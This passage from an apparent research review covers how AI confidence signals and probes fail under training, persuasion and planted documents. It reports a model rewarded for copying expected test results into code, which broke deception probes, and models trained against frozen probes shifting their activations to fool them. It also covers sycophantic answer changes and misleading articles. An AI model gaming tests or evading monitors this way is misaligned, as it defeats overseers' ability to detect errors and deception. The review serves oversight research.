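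The accuracy advantage may have less to do with RLCR's reward than they suggest. Their correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. The second score is the fairer comparison, since RLCR also states a confidence, and RLCR's 56.5% is less than a point below it. A later study by other researchers, described below, tested both methods on the same base model and found no accuracy advantage for separate rewards (64.7% against 65.3% for RLCR). Separate rewards gave somewhat better calibration (ECE of 0.122 against 0.145) but separated correct from incorrect answers less well (AUROC of 0.782 against 0.824), so RLCR would have been the better choice in that study for an overseer deciding which answers to check.

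Ma and colleagues' confidence reward is also flawed, because it uses the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, and absolute distance isn't a proper scoring rule. The target blends the share of sampled answers to the question that were right with whether the current answer is right. Suppose the two have equal weight and the model gets a question right 60% of the time. The target is then 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which it has given minimizes the expected distance by stating 80%. With squared distance, it would do best to state 60%, its actual accuracy. Tan and colleagues also point out that this reward doesn't guarantee calibration.

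### A narrow starting range

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open-weight models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

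The bunching slows learning because, as with whole responses in RLVR, the push on each number is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model states either 95% or 40% for answers that are right 40% of the time, and states 40% in only 1% of its responses. The push towards 40% is then about 0.003. If the model already stated 40% in 20% of its responses, the push would be about 0.048, or 16 times as strong. Many training runs compare eight sampled responses at a time, and about 92% of such groups would contain no response stating 40% when the model states it only 1% of the time.

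When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept stating one of a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In their final evaluation, however, RLCR did improve the ranking. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.824 for the RLCR model, compared with 0.719 for the original model.

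To widen the range, they added a supervised fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses per question and gave each a confidence target that combines the question's success rate with whether that response was correct. They then drew the same number of examples for each target value, so the model practised stating low confidence as often as high. It learned to reason only from the correct responses, but learned to state its confidence from all of them. Each cell below gives the result without this stage, then with it.

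| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| Separate rewards | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |

Three other methods also improved, and average accuracy rose slightly. These gains don't prove that the narrow range was the main obstacle, because the extra stage also teaches calibrated numbers directly. Without any reinforcement learning, that stage reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.142. But it made the ranking worse on other subjects, where AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the improved ranking there needed reinforcement learning too.

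A developer's statement that a model had "calibration training" isn't enough for an overseer to trust the model's stated confidence. If the model still uses only a handful of confidence levels, its average confidence may be right even though its confidence on a hard question is far too high.

### Training the statement to match a probe

A developer can also teach a model to state what a probe reads. The overseer then gets something like the probe's estimate without access to the activations. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did this with two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and the eight-billion-parameter Ministral 3:

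1. They trained a probe on the activations just before the final answer, using 10,000 trivia questions.
2. The model answered training questions 20 times each, and the probe scored every response.
3. They replaced each confidence number in the text with the probe's score, and a second language model helped discard responses whose wording no longer fitted the number.
4. They fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

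After training, the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on three sets of factual questions outside the training data, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Ministral improved by a similar amount. Recalibrating Qwen's original stated confidence on the trivia questions would have lowered its ECE on the new questions only to 0.274. Qwen's trained stated confidence was still somewhat less well calibrated than its teacher, the original Qwen probe, which had an average ECE of about 0.06 on the same three sets.

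Training on the probe's estimates gave better calibration than training on the model's measured success rate on each question, which gave an ECE of 0.227, even though the success rate was the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report the probe's estimate because the estimate comes from its own activations, whereas it can only memorize the rest of the variation in its success rate. A competing method, which trained only the final number against outcomes, ranked answers even better on the new questions (0.815). But among its responses that also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% when training used probe labels.

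The trained model inherits the probe's weaknesses along with its strengths. The probe was good at recognizing which questions Qwen could answer, but only modestly good at telling right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC 0.65). It also missed consistent errors. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers reordered the options and looked at questions where the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Average confidence in those answers ranged from 65% to 89% across the signals tested, with the probe averaging 67%.

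After this training, the stated number and the probe no longer count as two pieces of evidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a high reading from either signal is four times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Two high readings raise the odds that an answer is right to 16 to 1 (94%) if the signals' errors are independent, but only to 4 to 1 (80%), the same as one high reading, if one signal copies the other. Signals from one model are never fully independent, but before this training they are often only weakly related, so each can reveal some of the other's errors.

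Rewarding stated confidence against outcomes ties it less closely to the probe, because the training signal is whether answers were right, not the probe's output. In the Qwen model that Sarfati and colleagues trained to state calibrated confidence, a probe still ranked answers better than stated confidence did. An overseer who wants to keep a probe as a second check on a trained model should fit a new one and test on labelled answers whether it adds information beyond the stated confidence.

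In the drug-dose case, a model trained to match its probe would state about 40% instead of 95%, and the pharmacist would check the dose without anyone reading the activations. But if the probe wrongly gave 90%, the model would state about 90% too. Because training had made the two signals agree, the overseer would need evidence from outside the model, such as a dosing reference, to catch the error.

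## What happens when token probabilities or probes are trained on

Training a model to state the confidence its probe reads changes the stated number but doesn't reward any change in the reading. A developer can also train on an internal signal directly, by rewarding the model for confident token probabilities or for activations that a probe scores highly. This may improve the model's answers, but it makes the signal less useful to an overseer, because a high reading may show only that the model learned to produce high readings.

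### Rewarding a model for being certain

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually needs an answer key. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, did without one by rewarding low entropy. For a response of $L$ tokens, where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$ at position $i$, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\ln p_i(v)$$

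This reward is the negative of the average entropy, and it is calculated without using the correct answer. If a model divides its probability equally among four tokens, the entropy at that position is 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, so the reward is higher.

The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared several rewards. The last two columns separate AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, from the other four question sets.

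| Reward | Accuracy, all five sets | AIME | Other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% | 11.0% | 60.1% |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| Random | 52.8% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 55.9% | 17.2% | 65.6% |
| Low entropy | 57.7% | 27.0% | 65.4% |

Rewarding low entropy did best on average, but its lead over rewarding majority agreement comes entirely from AIME, where it amounts to about three problems. Rewarding the answer format alone produced about a third of the gain, and so did random rewards. On four of the five test sets, the researchers trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The fifth, a set of school mathematics problems, had separate training questions. On that set, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 38.1% to 49.2%, while the five other models gained about one percentage point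 or less.

Rewarding confidence can work because the responses a model is more certain of are often more accurate even before training, so certainty can be an imperfect substitute for known correct answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that certainty was most strongly linked to accuracy in the last few tokens, where the model gives its final answer. They also show average accuracy and confidence rising together during training, and take this as support for using confidence as a reward. But this doesn't establish that the finished model's more confident answers are more likely to be right, which is what an overseer needs to know.

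### Why the rewarded certainty stops being evidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that come from a model's own certainty or from agreement among its answers. It concludes that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, making answers that were already likely more likely, whether or not they are right.

Like RLVR, training on token probabilities can raise accuracy while making the model overconfident. It can also stop the probabilities from ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model answers questions with two options. On half of them, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 90%, and that answer is right 90% of the time. On the other half, both figures are 60%. The model samples from these probabilities, so it sometimes gives the answer with the lower probability. Training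 then sharpens the distribution until the model always gives its preferred answer, which now has a probability of 100% on every question.

| | Before training | After complete sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 75% |
| Token confidence of the answers given | 90%, 60%, 40% or 10% | 100% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.5 |

After token probabilities are trained on, token confidence is the same for an answer with a 90% chance of being right as for one with a 60% chance, so an overseer can't use it to decide which answer to check.

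Sharpening, which makes a model give its preferred answer more often, lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is usually wrong. For example, if a model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time on two-choice questions, and that answer is right on 30% of them, accuracy falls from 46% to 30% when the model always gives it.

Partial sharpening does less damage. Raising every probability to the same power greater than 1 and rescaling is equivalent to setting a temperature below 1, and temperature scaling could reverse it. But real training doesn't sharpen the probabilities equally on every question, so an overseer can't assume that a single correction will restore the original probabilities.

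He and colleagues found that accuracy first rose and then fell with every method of this kind. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on the training settings. They propose using the number of steps before this collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on small, specialized datasets, however, avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. Accuracy also kept improving when the reward instead came from having the model verify answers, in tasks where checking is easier than solving.

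*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares GRPO training on true answers, on the model's own majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the majority answers helped at first, then performance fell rapidly. Before the fall, the majority answers the model was training on became steadily less accurate. Removing the wrong ones stabilized training, which suggests they were the main cause. But removing them requires outside information about which answers are wrong, which the model's agreement with itself can't supply.

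These studies concentrate on accuracy, so the evidence on calibration comes mostly from related training. In the closest test, Jin and colleagues added a small entropy penalty to RLVR, and overconfidence increased. They also found that ordinary GRPO narrowed the gap in average probability between right and wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it had in a Qwen model. When they trained Llama only on tokens from responses that scored no better than average, the average probability of both right and wrong answers rose, even though this training should have made those responses less likely. The gap between right and wrong answers stayed wider than under full GRPO.

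Ordinary RLVR already concentrates probability, which makes a pure entropy reward more worrying. A correctness reward gives nothing for a confident wrong answer, but an entropy reward can be as high for that answer as for a right one, so less prevents confidence from rising on questions the model gets wrong.

### What training does to a probe

When training a model, a developer may leave a probe out of the objective, train the model against a frozen probe, or train against a probe while refitting it as the model changes.

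A probe can stop working even when it is not part of the training objective. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on training with model internals, describes an experiment in which Taufeeque and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write short programs. Copying the expected test result into the program earned the highest reward, and no probe affected the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 before training to between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards.

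Deception probes failed even when they were refitted to the trained model using general examples of deception, but a probe fitted to examples of the shortcut itself still detected it with an AUROC of 1.00. The share of responses in which the model described the shortcut as acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the deception probes may have stopped responding because the model no longer represented the shortcut as deceptive. Whether or not that is the reason, an overseer relying on those probes to catch shortcuts would miss them.

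Training against a frozen probe creates a different problem, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines. The researchers fitted a probe to give each token a score $z$, which was positive if the token's activations $h_t$ indicated an unwanted property. They then trained the model to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1+z(h_t)\big)+\beta\,D$$

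where $n$ is the number of tokens in its replies. The first term is zero once every score is at or below −1. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. The training worked backwards through the probe, so it could change how the model represented a reply as well as which reply it gave.

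In tests of compliance with harmful requests rather than honesty, training against a single frozen probe reduced the probe loss to zero, but much of the behaviour persisted. The activations had shifted. For example, if unwanted replies score 2 on average and acceptable ones −2, a shift that lowers every score by 4 changes the averages to −2 and −6. The frozen probe then classes both groups as acceptable, but they are as far apart as before, so a newly fitted probe can still separate them. In the two models tested, new linear probes had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 after the training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models.

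Refitting the probe after every model update changed the model's behaviour as well as the score. The refitted probe followed the changing activations, and its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. An overseer who kept a copy of the original probe as an independent check would therefore need to refit that copy too.

### Honesty after training against updated probes

The same researchers used updated probes to make Qwen3-14B more honest. They fitted the probes to activations from 16 layers, using examples in which a model either had or had not followed an instruction to deceive. They trained Qwen3-14B for up to 30 steps, with 16 prompts per step. They then tested its honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. A reply counts as dishonest if it contradicts that belief.

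| Training | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

When training used several probes, the model had to satisfy all of them at once. The trained model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original model's, and its replies remained coherent. For example, when a user asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented evidence, while the trained model said the animal was real.

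These honesty scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts used to compute them. That is also too few prompts to rank the probe designs reliably. But the improvement is too large to be explained by checkpoint selection alone. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from refitting the probes, since all the reported honesty runs used updated probes and the evidence that frozen probes fail comes from the other trait.

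After the training, dishonesty was still easy to detect on familiar data. Freshly fitted linear probes had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on held-out examples of the kind they were fitted to, compared with 0.99 in the original model. On a separate deception game they scored 0.99 or better. On MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty, they scored only 0.69 to 0.72, but the same kind of probe had scored only 0.73 on the original model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* thus shows that training reduced the overseer's ability to detect dishonesty only slightly, though that ability was already weak on MASK.

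### Honesty probes are not confidence probes

These results measure honesty rather than confidence. An honesty probe predicts whether a model is saying something it believes to be false, not whether the answer is wrong. In the drug-dose case, a model that believes a wrong dose could score well on the honesty probe but get 40% from the correctness probe, and making it more honest on MASK wouldn't correct the dose.

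Training on the two kinds of probe also creates different incentives. A model can satisfy an honesty probe by saying what it believes, which it can usually do. If a developer rewards high readings from a correctness probe, the model can satisfy it properly only by being right, and it doesn't know the answer to many questions. Shifting the activations may then be the easiest way to raise the score. A shift that adds 4 to every logit would turn readings of 88% and 12% into 99.8% and 88%. The probe would still rank the answers correctly, but an overseer with a 70% threshold would accept all of them. This risk is inferred from the frozen-probe results, not from a measured effect on confidence.

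It is safer to use a correctness probe to supply labels for the model's stated confidence, as Xi and colleagues did, because this doesn't reward the model for changing the probe's reading. They chose this method after several attempts to reward calibrated stated confidence directly failed. In the longest attempt, which ran for 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure is only weak evidence against such rewards in general.

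### Probes that reward a model for correcting itself

The experiment closest to confidence is one by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, because their probes look for hallucinations, here meaning factual claims that a search does not support. They trained Gemma 3 12B to correct long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history:

1. One probe marked the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated how likely each claim was to be a hallucination.
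2. When that estimate was high, the model reconsidered the claim and chose to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A separate probe scored the retraction or correction, and that score, combined with a check on whether the text was readable and relevant, became the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. The researchers estimate that computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for 300 steps of training, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had graded every response.

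The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Monitoring and correcting the original model in the same way reduced its hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit came from using probes as monitors rather than training on them. Inserting corrections also led the model to make about 7% fewer claims. Without them, the trained model made as many claims as the original.

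The researchers sampled up to 256 possible corrections for each hallucination from the untrained model, then picked the best one using either the probes or the model's own scores from 1 to 10. With 256 samples, the corrections picked using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those picked using the model's scores. The model's activations contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written scores did not.

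### Why the reward did not break these probes

Prasad and colleagues used one group of probes to detect hallucinations and a separate group in the reward. They ran the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could change its reward only by changing what it wrote.

The way the reward enters training matters as well. If $h_\theta(y)$ stands for the activations of a model with weights $\theta$ on a response $y$, the frozen-probe experiment used the gradient of the probe's score, $\nabla_\theta\, z(h_\theta(y))$. This tells the training how to alter the activations even if the response stays the same. Policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, instead use the probe's score as a number $R$ that multiplies a different gradient:

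$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of the response. The gradient makes a high-scoring response more likely but contains no term that pushes the model to represent the same response differently. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* credits the formal proof to Taufeeque and colleagues. The proof doesn't rule out failure, since training can still favour responses whose wording happens to score well. Other experiments have shown that models can learn to evade probes under this indirect pressure.

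In the one training run compared, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. The hallucination probes also remained useful on the trained model. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. Before training, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94, but that test used different data with the claims already marked, so the figures don't show how much performance it lost.

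The researchers think the model learned to correct errors because that was easier than evading the probes, but they accept that more optimization might change this. Almost any model can retract a doubtful claim, so a reward that could be earned only by knowing the right answer would be a much harder test of the same design. The evaluation also used the same Gemini tools that had labelled the training data, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

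### Should developers train on their monitors?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, made the best-known case against this kind of training in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model produced it or on what their inspection techniques find. Developers use those techniques to find out whether a model is misbehaving. Training on the findings teaches the model to defeat the techniques, so developers lose the ability to detect misbehavior where they most need it. Byrnes (2026) quotes this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and considers it entirely right for the obvious ways of training language models.

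Byrnes allows for two exceptions. One would be an inspection technique thorough enough to catch every unwanted thought, which he considers unlikely. The other would be a system that keeps its beliefs separate from its desires, as he thinks the brain does, so that a reward based on reading the beliefs could change only the desires. In a later correction, he notes that even this system would learn to repeat any evasion it found by chance.

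In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, the interpretability researcher Nanda (2026) argues against treating the rule as settled. Nanda points out that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and whether internal signals are worse stand-ins than outputs is an empirical question. Internal signals could also help with things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model did something for the right reason. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn.

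Commenters on Nanda's post mainly reply that developers need a detector they have not trained on. If developers train on internal signals and then no longer detect the bad behaviour, they can't tell whether it has stopped or the signals no longer reveal it. One commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many methods, and that a model that evades a linear probe may still be readable by other means.

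Nanda worried more about probes that developers keep refitting than about frozen ones. He expected a new probe to work after a model was trained against a frozen one, but feared that repeated refitting would eventually make the model hard to probe. The later probe-training study supports his expectation about frozen probes. It found little sign that refitting makes models hard to probe, although some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers fitted a new probe after every update. Its runs lasted at most 50 steps, changed only a small set of added weights and penalized movement away from the original model, so the test was too mild to settle what would happen in a long training run at a large developer.

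The evidence favours Nanda's view that the research is worth doing, but it also supports keeping some detectors out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes a workable version of the rule, in which developers may train on an imperfect measure if they keep uncorrelated ones for validation. Correlation here can mean that two measures get worse together under training or that they miss the same errors, and either is hard to establish in advance.

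Sampling agreement is a poor check on a model rewarded for low entropy, because the reward also makes its answers more uniform. A second probe fitted to the same labels may share the first one's blind spots. Labelled answers kept out of training are a better check, since they show directly how often the model is wrong. Before acting on the probe's 40% for the drug dose, an overseer should ask the developer whether that probe, or anything similar, was part of the training objective. If it was, the overseer needs to test the probe on new dosing questions with known answers, even if it worked well before the model was trained on it.

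## How prompts, users and motives to mislead move each signal

A confidence signal can become unreliable without further training, because the prompt, documents and a user's replies can all change the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities or a probe's reading. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), average stated confidence hardly moved as the prompt raised the penalty for wrong answers. The attitude cues that Zhang and colleagues tested inflated stated confidence without bringing it closer to token confidence. A user who disputes an answer, a document that misleads the model, or a motive to hide what the model knows can do more damage than these changes to the prompt.

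### Asking the same question twice

*Not One Belief* measures four signals in the same short conversations. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The user then sent a second message, and the model answered again. In some messages the user only asked again, agreed or objected, while in others the user named an answer, right or wrong.

Naming an answer mattered much more than the user's attitude. The model corrected none of its 81 wrong answers when the user asked again, but it corrected 57 when the user named the right answer. It changed 77 right answers to wrong ones when the user named a wrong answer, and 71 when the user objected without offering an alternative. Such objections led it to correct only 12 wrong answers.

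The four signals were stated confidence, token confidence, the model's true-or-false verdict on its own answer, and a probe fitted to the activations of the first answers and then frozen. Here the conversation changed while the model stayed the same. The table gives the average change in each signal on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second message | Stated confidence | Token confidence | Model's verdict | Probe |
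|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Objects and names the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

Most worryingly, the probe's reading rose by 0.38 in the 81 cases where the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked again, which the averages don't show. In 67 of these cases the second answer was identical to the first, and the reading still rose by 0.40. These answers were still wrong, so the higher reading was not evidence that they were right.

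Part of this rise comes from how the experiment fitted the probe. It had trained on these same first answers and ranked them perfectly, so its readings for wrong answers started near zero and almost any change would have raised them. With a probe fitted on other questions, the rise was 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The rise was not consistent across the four other models tested this way, so an overseer should test for this effect rather than assume every probe has it.

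*Not One Belief* concludes that the Qwen probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth. The model's repeated errors are the best evidence for this. The other results would also fit a probe that tracks correctness, since its reading rose by 0.64 when the model adopted the right answer and fell by 0.35 when it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. So the probe contained some information about correctness, but it was misleading about repeated errors.

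A repeated answer is easier to predict because it already appears in the conversation, which probably explains much of the rise in token confidence. It doesn't fully explain the rise in the probe's score, because the two increases were only weakly related among the repeated errors.

The next table scores each signal against correctness before and after the user objected and named a wrong answer.

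| Signal | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.564 → 0.729 |
| Token confidence | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.852 → 0.630 |
| Model's verdict | 0.220 → 0.203 | 0.852 → 0.862 |
| Probe, tested on other questions | 0.118 → 0.260 | 0.848 → 0.649 |

Both internal signals lost most of their ability to rank answers, so reading confidence from inside the model did not protect against persuasion. Stated confidence ranked answers better than before but was far too low throughout, averaging 28% when accuracy was 59% and 10% when accuracy was 44%.

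When the user invited the model to abstain if unsure, it abstained on 94% of the repeated errors but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. Starting a new chat corrected none of the errors.

### Calibrating a probe for later turns

Other tests of persuasion also found damage, but not always to the same signals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, challenged three open-weight models with randomly chosen persuasive replies. These are their calibration errors on trivia questions for two of the models:

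| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B, first → second turn | Qwen2.5-7B, first → second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.436 → 0.582 |
| Token confidence | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.241 → 0.334 |
| Model's verdict | 0.229 → 0.325 | 0.314 → 0.383 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.198 → 0.281 | 0.150 → 0.255 |
| Probe trained on both turns | 0.050 → 0.023 | 0.077 → 0.031 |

Persuasion worsened the calibration of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in this experiment but improved it in *Not One Belief*. The model's verdict was also no longer stable. The two experiments used different wording for their requests and persuasive messages. An overseer therefore can't conclude from one experiment that the model's verdict is immune to persuasion.

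The probe stayed calibrated because its training included conversations in which a user had pushed back. Zhang, Li and colleagues grouped answers by token confidence separately for each turn, and trained the probe to match the accuracy of each group. Pooling all turns when forming the groups made the probe worse, raising its error from 0.066 to 0.213 for Llama.

The probe's low calibration error doesn't show that it could identify which answers had gone wrong, because it may partly have learned how accurate the model usually is after a persuasive message. Llama's Brier score over all turns was 0.200 for the probe and 0.222 for token confidence, a much smaller advantage for the probe than in calibration error.

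### Conversations that reverse a truth probe

Longer conversations can reverse a probe's readings on one topic without changing its readings on others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to separate true from false answers to basic yes-or-no questions, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which the model spoke about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

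By the end of the conversation, the probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, so its internal representation had shifted along with its answers. On general science questions, the probe still separated true from false answers, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. An overseer could easily miss the problem, because testing the probe mid-conversation with a question about sound in a vacuum would show it working even if its readings on the topic under discussion were reversed.

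This also happened in conversations the model had not written. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the readings changed little in the smallest model tested. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows. They tested only a few conversations, and one was about the model's own consciousness, where the "factual" answer is open to dispute.

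*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reported a more reassuring result, that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said without substantially changing its internal representation of truth. Only character training, which trains a personality into the model, began to shift that representation. The two studies used different conversations and probes, which may explain why their results differ.

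### Removing evidence and planting it

Documents can influence a model as strongly as users do. *Not One Belief* added one retrieved sentence to conversations in which four models had repeated a wrong answer. Sentences containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, compared with 2% to 12% for sentences without it. On questions the models had answered correctly, sentences without the answer reduced accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

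The written reasoning doesn't always show such influence. When Sarfati and colleagues removed single news articles from their forecaster's prompts, the forecast shifted by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases, the reasoning didn't reflect the shift, although the probe usually moved with the forecast. Across all 1,303 removals, the rank correlation between the size of the forecast's shift and the amount of change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

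Some of these apparent hidden influences may be due to chance. Each forecast was an average of three responses. If single responses vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about eight, so a five-point shift can occur without any influence from the missing article. The comparison of reasoning texts was also crude. It measured overlapping words and characters, so it could miss a small edit that changed the argument.

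The researchers then planted a misleading article in each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). An overseer could therefore usually have found the article's influence by reading the model's written reasoning.

Across both experiments, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 83.6% of cases. An overseer can therefore detect a document's influence by running the model with and without it and comparing the probe's readings. But the comparison shows only that the document mattered. Suppose that without a planted article, the forecast is 30% and the probe gives 35%, and that both rise to about 80% with it. The jump reveals the article's influence, but the probe's new reading supports the false forecast.

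The probe's training may explain this. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved articles contained the right answer, and on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe trained on such cases can learn to associate clear support in the prompt with correct forecasts, and a convincing false article also provides clear support. In the drug-dose case, a forged guideline could raise the probe's reading from 40% to 90%, and only checking the guideline itself would reveal the error.

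### Photographs too dark to read

Poor input can also make both kinds of signal fail, even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images, each with about two billion parameters. The models identified the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test after degrading the images in six ways, such as blur, compression and low light, at three levels of severity.

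One model, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its token confidence was usually much better than its stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers. Under strong glare, for example, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69. But many of the comparisons rest on very few errors. Qwen2-VL was 99% accurate on the original images, so token confidence's AUROC of 0.92 there depends on a single wrong answer, and the narrow confidence interval around that AUROC is misleading.

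The other model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a confidence. Even the best of three prompts produced a readable number in only one of five trials. SmolVLM's token confidence was above chance in every condition, but often not by enough to rule out luck with 100 images.

On the darkest images, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and its token confidence by 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%. Token confidence was close to useless for finding errors in both models.

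Recalibrating on the clear images with a temperature of 0.5 raised a confidence of 90% to about 99%. This matched the accuracy on clear images but increased the calibration error on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers. The study covers only two small models and one set of food photographs, but the same problem could affect any signal that an overseer calibrates on clean data.

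### Why a correctness probe can miss a lie

A model that accepts a user's wrong answer may still represent it as wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) by how active they were when models agreed with a wrong user, and again by how active they were when models lied on instruction. The two rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.93 in seven models. This suggests that giving in to a user and lying have something in common, although part of the overlap may be due to heads that are active in many tasks.

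*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In an honest mistake, the model believes the false statement it makes. A correctness probe normally learns from right answers and honest mistakes, so its training data may contain no lies.

A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a model's activations contain two features. The first, $k$, is 1 if the model knows the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. The second, $m$, is 1 if the model says what it believes and −1 if it says something else. The probe computes

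$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_k k+w_m m+b)}}$$

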